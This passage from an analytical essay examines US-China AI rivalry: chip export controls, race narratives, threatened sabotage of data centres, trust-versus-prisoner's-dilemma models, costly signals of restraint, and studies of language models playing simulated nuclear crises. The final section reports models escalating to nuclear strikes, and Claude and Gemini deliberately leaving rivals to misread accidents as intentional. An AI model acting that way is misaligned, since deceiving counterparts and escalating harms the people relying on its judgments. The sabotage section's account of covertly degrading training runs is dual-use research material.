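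It is much less certain that the 2017 plan led to the 2022 controls than that AlphaGo influenced the PLA. The controls came five years after the plan, and the Commerce Department justified them by citing the PLA's use of supercomputers. Kot traces American suspicion back to the 1990s, but he studied only one pair of countries and acknowledges that this limits his conclusions. Zeng says that American talk of a Chinese victory motivated the controls, but does not test the claim.

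Another explanation, from Xiao, is that governments tend to impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage. On this account, the United States acted because China was close to making what it needed itself. Washington's motive would then resemble that of preventive war, and China would have brought on the controls by trying to become less vulnerable to them. But if the PLA still wants American-designed chips years later, China was not as close to independence as this explanation suggests.

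### How the rule looked from Beijing

The United States could have refused those 855 harmless orders because it feared the other 45, or because it wanted to keep China poorer. Either motive would have produced much the same rule, so Beijing could not infer the motive from the rule. Kot quotes a Western analyst who thought the controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

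Later additions to the controls made the American explanation harder to believe. The Biden administration had spoken of a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning strict protection for a few technologies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how the yard kept growing as Washington added chips, equipment, software and memory. Its author thinks the second Trump administration has moved from denying China technology to contesting control of the world's AI industry, and cites the American AI Action Plan of 2025, which calls for exporting a complete set of American hardware, models, applications and standards to allies.

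According to a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China to build its own technology. The State Council had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, so that aim predates the controls. The controls more plausibly changed what companies wanted. Chinese companies had little reason to choose weaker domestic chips while they could buy the best American ones, and the controls ended that access.

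Americans have also made it harder to tell business from defence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, whose laboratory had built AlphaGo, was now a military AI contractor, as Chinese officers had more or less assumed in 2016. The American paper that accused China of seeking dominance is itself about drawing more commercial AI companies into defence work. Kania notes that Chinese planners developed military-civil fusion partly by studying how well the Americans did this.

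In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after its employees protested, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to turn the PLA down. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that this difference may not reassure anyone, because foreign governments might believe that companies' ties to the state are close even where they are loose. A Chinese planner also has to consider what American companies would do in a crisis, and Google's freedom to refuse in 2018 is a poor guide to that.

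### Is there a race?

In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre objected to the phrase "AI arms race". Scholars generally use "arms race" to mean abnormally fast growth in military spending by rivals reacting to each other, and military AI was a small part of defence budgets. He still thought the competition was dangerous, mainly because it could push armies to use systems before testing them properly. Most AI spending is still commercial, and whether it counts as arming depends on how much of it the military could use. Military-civil fusion and the Pentagon contracts make that hard to judge.

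In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a narrower contest, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI would match capable people at most mental work, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Some strategists believe that the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

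Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to win this race. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to get there first. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell its capable H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

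Several China specialists agree that Beijing's priority is using AI throughout the economy. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming at this rather than at AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* finds the same emphasis in the "AI+" plan of August 2025. Opinion inside China is divided, according to American Affairs, and the heads of two start-ups, Moonshot and Zhipu, say openly that their mission is AGI.

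Johnson (2025) reads the AI+ plan differently, as proof that the Chinese state has written AGI into its modernisation programme. He notes that some provinces have had AGI initiatives since 2020. The PLA is also interested in AGI. In January 2025 Hu Xiaofeng, whose work on AlphaGo had been influential, co-wrote a full-page article on AGI and war for the PLA's newspaper (*PLA Daily Translation*, 2026).

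The disagreement resembles the one over the 2017 plan and is narrower than it looks. Johnson says Beijing regards breakthroughs and everyday use as supporting each other, so a government could want better models without wanting to be first to superintelligence. There is strong evidence that China is competing in military AI but only thin evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, though a state racing in secret would also say little about it in public.

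Much more of the racing talk comes from Americans. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In September President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to lead.

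The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, suspect that some of these people believe the story and others exaggerate. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears China more than unregulated AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up better for superintelligence than for AI in general, because China's State Council itself called AI a focus of international competition in 2017 and Chinese defence suppliers have also played up the American lead.

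Talk of a race could still bring one about. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete if the American story of a race takes hold. The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo supports them indirectly. A demonstration that no government had staged set off a surge of Chinese military writing, though the officers who reacted wanted to catch up in military AI and were not trying to build a superintelligence.

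The best-known argument for racing anyway is that a country well ahead could slow down at the critical moment and use part of its lead to make its systems safe, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead that way. They also doubt that either side would know how far ahead it was, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. A government that misjudged its lead could cut corners on safety for no reason, or slow down too late.

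They recommend that governments do more safety research, together where possible and alone where not, and share the results. Their precedent is permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority, which the United States told the Soviets about during the Cold War. They also expect sharing to signal a wish to cooperate, but the signal is weak. By their own argument, no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so an expansionist state would share its safety methods too. Beijing would therefore learn little about American motives if Washington shared its methods, although sharing them could still prevent an accident.

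## AI data centres: threats of sabotage and promises of restraint

Rivals that can't measure each other's progress in AI can still take satellite pictures of each other's data centres, where companies train and run AI systems. A company may build a data centre only to sell a chatbot, but a foreign government that expects such sites to produce a superintelligence, and with it a decisive strategic advantage, may see a threat to its independence. The company's expenses for land, chips and electricity don't reflect the fear it causes that government.

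### What outsiders can see

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence, because rivals could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers. If an analyst works out from a site's power lines and cooling equipment that it draws 500 megawatts, and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site can run roughly 330,000 chips.

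The analyst still wouldn't know what the chips were doing. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot, simulate proteins, pick out targets in drone footage or train the next model, and their owner can switch them between these jobs with a command. For reasons like these, Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into their dead zone, where arms control usually fails.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. This test worked better when they proposed it than it does now, since companies build the very largest data centres to serve paying customers, and several of them also say openly that they want to build AGI. A satellite picture can show that a site is big enough for such a project, but not whether the project exists or whether an army is waiting for the results.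 Katzke and Futerman add that the test would get weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing.

Almost any company that sells AI would want a new data centre, so building one is poor evidence of hostile motives. It is better evidence of what the owner will be able to do, and that may be enough to frighten a rival.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

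One response to a rival's AI project is to threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI.

They reason that a rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and would put every other state at the rival's mercy if the rival kept control. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Because every state can work this out, none would try for a monopoly.

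The methods escalate, starting with spying. Next come insiders who tamper with the training data, and hackers who covertly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. More severe methods are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power stations, and then missile strikes on the data centres themselves, though they think states would probably not need such strikes. The most severe are threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

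Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the situation between the AI powers, because data centres are so difficult to protect. Nobody can defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site while the owner was still digging. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, on the model of the 1972 ABM Treaty. Like missile defences, fortifications cannot attack anyone, but a rival could take them as a sign that the owner means to finish the project whatever others think. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see into them, and explain in advance what would provoke which kind of attack.

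MAIM depends on one government correctly judging what another is doing inside a building. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that its project is too dangerous. Suppose a government watches 50 large sites, one of which hides a bid for dominance. Even if its spies have a 90% chance of spotting that site and wrongly suspect only 10% of the others, they will flag, on average, about five harmless sites and 0.9 dangerous ones. If the government sabotaged every site it flagged, more than four in five attacks would hit harmless sites. The victims would know that they were harmless and would take the attack as proof of hostility.

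The right time to act is also hard to judge. A developer may make a large advance by finding a better training method, which would not show up in satellite images. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but if it acts early it will mostly hit ordinary businesses.

The quiet methods at the bottom of the ladder are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. But if hackers degrade a training run so subtly that the owner blames its own engineers, the owner learns nothing about what rivals will tolerate. Training runs also fall short for ordinary reasons, so a nervous government might blame a foreign hacker for a programming error.

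There is also a danger of escalation. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In the terms used here this would be preventive war, since the attacker would be acting on what the United States might be able to do later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. They offer this as a reason not to start one, and it is a good reason if governments heed it, but if a government goes ahead anyway, the threat meant to deter it could lead to war.

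Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, of the RAND Corporation, at the low end. One reason for doubt is that nobody knows whether AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The country would have to find or stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines. A government that attacked American data centres would accept an immediate risk of nuclear war to avoid a danger that might never arrive. Milder sabotage is easier to imagine, because hackers can deny what they did and the victim has less reason to retaliate.

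### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Two rivals could also agree not to race. Whether either would keep the agreement depends on how each country ranks four outcomes. Katzke and Futerman think the ranking makes cooperation possible, and call the situation a trust dilemma:

both hold back > race alone > both race > hold back alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best two outcomes change places:

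race alone > both hold back > both race > hold back alone

In a trust dilemma, a country wants to hold back if it is sure its rival will too, and it races only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wants to race whatever the rival does, so even perfect trust doesn't help. In the game Acemoglu and Wolitzky used to explain mistrust, the players rank the outcomes as in a trust dilemma.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that can produce either ranking. Two countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one, and one of them will reach AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance of winning falls to *x*. If either goes fast, both countries suffer a loss *c*, which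 stands for accidents, misuse and war.

The table gives one country's payoffs. In the last two columns, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is a quarter, and only the size of the shared danger differs.

| Outcome | Katzke and Futerman's illustration | Abraham and colleagues' formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | ½*A* + ½*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Races alone | 2 | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 70 | 50 |
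| Both race | 1 | ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 30 | 10 |

When the danger is 10, each country's best outcome is to race alone, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 30, the best outcome is for both to hold back, and the ranking matches Katzke and Futerman's. The best outcome changes when the danger, *c*, equals (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), a country's average gain from going fast while its rival is careful. Here that is a quarter of 80, or 20.

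The same two quantities determine how much trust cooperation needs. In the RAND model, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back exceeds the gain from going fast divided by the danger. With a gain of 20 and a danger of 30, a country must be at least 67% sure that its rival is holding back. With the same gain and a danger of 200, 10% is enough. The threshold is 11% with Katzke and Futerman's own numbers, so they say an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed a good deal.

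The disagreement is about whether the danger is large compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the two grow together. If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, rivals have more reason to attack the project, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, and a system that escaped control could overpower armies. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, and list a link between them as a question for later work. But a link alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because if the prize and the danger both double, their ratio stays the same. Katzke and Futerman need the danger to grow faster than the prize, and they make this plausible without estimating either.

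One of their own examples shows how a sensible government could still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. The United States therefore builds one, but it would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

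Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each, so countries care about what they earn along the way. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, going fast beats mutual restraint by 10. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can hold as long as careful development earns about 0.5 more per round than going fast. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 10 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear whether careful development would earn more, since the companies' haste suggests they expect the opposite.

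Both models assume that the two countries have the same payoffs and know it, but real governments don't know each other's payoffs. China might see itself as being in a trust dilemma but suspect that American leaders value dominance for its own sake, which would make theirs a prisoner's dilemma. If China needs to be 67% sure of American restraint before it will hold back, and sees a 40% chance that American leaders value dominance this way, it will race, even if the Americans are thinking the same about China.

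### When inspection helps spies

Inspections could build the missing trust, but they can also reveal secrets. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued in 2020 that this risk is the main reason arms control is so rare, and Katzke and Futerman discuss their work.

Better inspection may not remove distrust over AI data centres. A photograph of a missile silo shows a rival that the silo exists but very little about how to build a better missile. To confirm that a data centre is not training a superintelligence, inspectors would have to learn something about what it is training and how. A competitor would most like to have that information, since a training method is much easier to copy than a building. It would also help a saboteur, who needs to know which of 50 sites matters and where its weak points are. A government that expects sabotage therefore has reason to refuse inspection even if it is not training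 a superintelligence, and its refusal would look suspicious.

The ideal device would show only whether a site was keeping to the agreement. Patell and Guest describe the technology for checking claims about AI systems as still fairly new. Inspectors would also have to establish that no secret system existed elsewhere, which might mean tracking most of a country's large computers. As an easier precaution, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training runs separate from the computers that armed forces use, so that inspecting one reveals less about the other. They also think the danger is great enough that governments would accept some leaks.

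Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals who can steal American models can keep up without building everything themselves. If they can't steal them, attacking the data centres becomes more tempting. By this reasoning, a company that protects its models better could make a rival government more nervous.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua reported in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of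 talking* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 11 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had started, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The two governments use different names for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. According to the American one, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese one refers to an AI dialogue. President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it. Anyone who didn't know this could take the term in its usual sense and read American policy documents as plans for a machine far beyond human ability.

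The channel's most likely use is to prevent the mistake described above, in which a government takes a software fault for an attack, because the government could ask the other side about it. The channel does not bind either side to slow down.

### Ways to show restraint

Patell and Guest assume the United States may get powerful AI well before anyone else. They ask how, acting alone, it could persuade rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use its lead to destroy their independence. Reassuring rivals would be in its own interest because it would make them less likely to start a preventive war. Patell and Guest sort the possible costly signals by when the sender bears the burden.

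| Signal | When the sender pays | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Researchers' time spent on making AI systems follow written rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A continuing budget for the same research |
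| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | Chips held in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them |

Sunk costs are the least effective signal of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cause the United States a loss of 50, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The rival attacks unless it sees an expensive gesture. A restrained government would spend up to 50 on the gesture to avoid war. An aggressive one would spend up to 150, because it would avoid war and also get to dominate its rivals. Since an aggressive government would spend any sum that a restrained one would, the rival cannot tell from the spending which kind it faces.

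Gorbachev's troop cuts signalled restraint because a tank division withdrawn from the border can't invade. Money spent on a gesture, by contrast, doesn't reduce a government's ability to use AI for conquest later. Instalment costs, which a government commits to paying over time, have the same defect because it pays them whatever it does.

Tying hands can work without revealing anything about motives. In the same example, if the penalty for breaking the vow were more than 100, even an aggressive government would keep it. The rival would be safe without finding out which kind of government it had faced. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments could hardly punish a country that had become strong enough to ignore them.

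Patell and Guest describe a power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which motives change. The officials who made the vow may leave, or may want different things once nobody can stop them. Jervis made the same point about successors in 1978. Even a rival that fully believes an American promise today still has to worry that the motives behind it will change.

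Placing AI chips abroad is an attempt to deal with the power shift. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely and indefinitely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could not simply wait for the chips to come home before attacking, because they would stay useful where they were and never need to return. However, an aggressive United States might take them back by force, and it would have to place enough of them abroad that losing them would be a serious loss. Patell and Guest admit that American governments are very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

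The strongest assurance would be a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes trampling impossible. Developers might build AI that couldn't design a decisive weapon, or that refused to, even on its owner's orders. But they cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. Permitted, ordinary research might still lead to weapons. The AI might also help to build a successor without the same limits, and a method for making such limits permanent could just as easily make bad principles permanent.

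A guarantee that covers only one kind of weapon would be easier to give. A weapon that fires only after its owner comes under attack could not start a war, though both sides would try to feed it false information about whether an attack had happened. A missile that shuts itself off when it crosses a certain border only has to detect its own location.

Patell and Guest think that no government will be certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage and use it. If a rival were certain, trying to reassure it would seem nearly hopeless. But a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Suppose it puts the chances of these at 80%, 70% and 60%. The overall chance that the United States gets the advantage and abuses it is then about 34%. If that outcome would be a loss of 100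 for the rival and a preventive war a loss of 30, the rival attacks when the chance is above 30%. American gestures that lowered the last estimate only from 60% to 50% would bring the overall chance down to 28%, and the rival would wait. Even weak signals that cannot prove American intentions may therefore be enough to prevent a war.

The rival's other two estimates can also change. Patell and Guest suggest relaxing American secrecy rules for weapons derived from AI, but they warn that rivals could infer from this that such weapons are coming. In the example, a rise in the first estimate from 80% to 90% would cancel most of the gain and push the total back above 30%.

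### Anthropic's six weeks

Companies do most American AI work, and one of them has tried restraint on its own. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage, in which Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely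 more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the next model can build on what the researchers learn. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

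Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company delayed by six weeks can lose customers even if the technology as a whole arrives only three days later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI, a rival, also wants to pace development, though a company gives up nothing until it holds something back. The American government made its main moves before the announcement, so they were not responses to the delay. The White House had already urged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and had begun its dialogue with China.

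The delay would be a costly signal only if a company bent on winning would lose too much by imitating it. A delay does put a company's lead at some risk if rivals are only a few months behind. But a company bent on winning would also want better security, because thieves could hand its lead to a competitor. Amodei says that Anthropic recruits people who choose it for its responsible practices, and that he tells them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, so that those companies copy the practices. If caution attracts talented staff, that benefit offsets part of the loss from delay, and a cynical company might be cautious for that reason. Outsiders also cannot easily distinguish a delay that a company chose from one that its engineers needed anyway.

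The six-week delay would mean even less to Beijing. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead, but the country gives up that much only if the other American companies also wait. The AI Futures Project estimates the loss at about 1%. In the same essay Amodei rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wants to keep the limits on chip exports. Katzke and Futerman had already cited an earlier essay of his, which called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", as a reason for China and Russia to worry. Beijing could fairly conclude that Anthropic is being careful about accidents and also wants the United States to win.

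Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. A pause of several months would be a much better signal than Anthropic's delay, because a government bent on dominance would be unlikely to give up the lead it needed. It would also be much riskier if China did not stop. The signal has to fall within the narrow range that Kydd described, where it is convincing but not too risky to send, and a lead of 6 to 12 months may not leave much room for that.

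The 14-day wait is a better design than the delay in one respect, because Anthropic bears the burden again with every new model. Anthropic has also begun to work with evaluators who have roughly the access of employees, so people outside its management could check that it keeps its word. That may reassure American readers, but a Chinese official would first have to trust the evaluators.

Those evaluators will face a problem like the satellite analyst's, because safety work and capability work can look the same even up close. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic must not use a new model to make later ones more capable, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Much safety research aims to get models to do what people ask. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but also easier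 to sell and more useful to an army. Patell and Guest conclude that spending on such research is weak evidence of a country's intentions, because any developer or government would want the results anyway.

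## AI systems as the parties

In the cases so far, people made the moves and other people interpreted them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do both. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model could still write the assessment a leader relies on to judge what a rival is planning. To see how models would interpret a rival's moves, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary states.

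### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which copies of one model played eight nations, named after colours, for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions. The researchers scored the actions for escalation, from −2 for peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear strike, and ran each set-up ten times.

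"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as leaders of simulated nations, and none reliably de-escalated over the 14 simulated days. Even in a scenario that began without any incident, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In every scenario, with every model, the nations built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear.

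Those models are several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all. In each game, the two players led nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention, and then chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

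At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a simulated accident escalated a slightly milder choice by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side eased off only a quarter of the time.

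The rules explain part of this. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that held back lost ground even if it had read its rival correctly. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, and in one, the player's government faced the threat of overthrow.

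### Why the models escalated

The models often wrote that their rivals were dangerous, but much of that came from their briefings. Payne had told one side that the opposing leader was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other that it faced an imperialist power determined to keep its hegemony. When GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's "leadership profile suggests erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance", it was repeating its briefing. In another scenario, Gemini read that the enemy was about to launch its missiles and that the window for pre-emption was closing, and it gave the closing window as a reason for starting a full-scale nuclear war on the fourth turn. Unlike the Marrs, who had to guess how often a harmless neighbour would buy a rifle, these models had already read that their rival was dangerous.

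Not every model took the briefings at face value. In the same missile scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the war it was supposed to prevent. It began by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini had reached a nuclear demonstration by the fifth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. The wording was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

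Excessive suspicion cannot explain all the escalation. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. Some of the most damaging mistakes came from too little fear. In two deadline games, Gemini took GPT-5.2's record of restraint as a sign that it was bluffing, and GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack.

The simulated accidents came closer to a true security dilemma. In 86% of the games, the program replaced at least one of a player's choices with a more violent one and told only that player. The player could have explained the accident in a public statement, but Payne quotes Claude and Gemini deciding instead to benefit from the rival's belief that the act was deliberate. A player that only sought security would usually want to clear up such a misunderstanding, but these two stood to gain from being feared.

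Models also escalated when they recognised the spiral. Playing against itself, Claude wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would encourage rivals elsewhere. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model, to rerun the 2024 scenario that had no opening incident, and found something similar. Adding a short note that adversaries may find offensive weapons threatening and may misread one's actions cut the average escalation score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%.

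If the nations had been arming because they overlooked one another's fear, the note should have had a larger effect. It might have failed because the model was small and the note added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. When Elbaum and Panter reduced the randomness in the model's word choices, the score fell by 48%, so some of the escalation probably came from occasional odd choices rather than from any view of the rival.

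Another possible cause is the text the models were trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they wind down, and that this may have biased the models toward escalation, but they did not test this. Rendall and colleagues quote James Johnson, who writes about AI and nuclear strategy, as similarly warning that systems trained on human data will inherit the biases of states.

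Jensen and colleagues provide better evidence. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, changing only which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers, including repeated runs. In the crisis scenarios, seven of the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios gave no information about North Korea's character, so the models must have learned that association in training. The association may be realistic, but a model helping another government interpret a North Korean move might treat it as evidence from the move itself.

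Wording mattered less in this test. Sentences that put the state's survival at stake and named a nuclear strike as an option raised the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models. That share ranged from 8% to 23% across the models. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, reordering the options each time, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

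The transcripts are poor evidence that models misjudge harmless rivals, because the experiments rarely included one. Even in the 2024 scenario without an opening incident, some nations had instructions to change the world order. The reasons a model writes down may also differ from what produced its choice. Payne made the models write their assessments before they acted, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

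### Greed, fear and mediators

A player may attack out of greed or out of fear, and standard games help tell the two apart. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short dilemmas, each built on a two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves, and they reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time.

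The average combines two kinds of failure. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may cheat for gain, but in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, the only reason to cheat is fear that the partner will. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of trust dilemmas, like a player who is tempted by gain but not especially afraid. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas and 31% of trust dilemmas. It seems to have been more worried about its partner letting it down than tempted to cheat, the combination that drives a security dilemma. Its partner was a copy of itself and just as cautious, which made its caution necessary.

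Wording changed the results here too. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points in games where the players' interests conflict. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish option in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that describes a rival to a model in numerical payoffs may therefore get more aggressive advice than one that describes the same situation in ordinary words.

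Communication also made a difference. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 320 games of up to ten rounds. In each round a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful rounds before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 |
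| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
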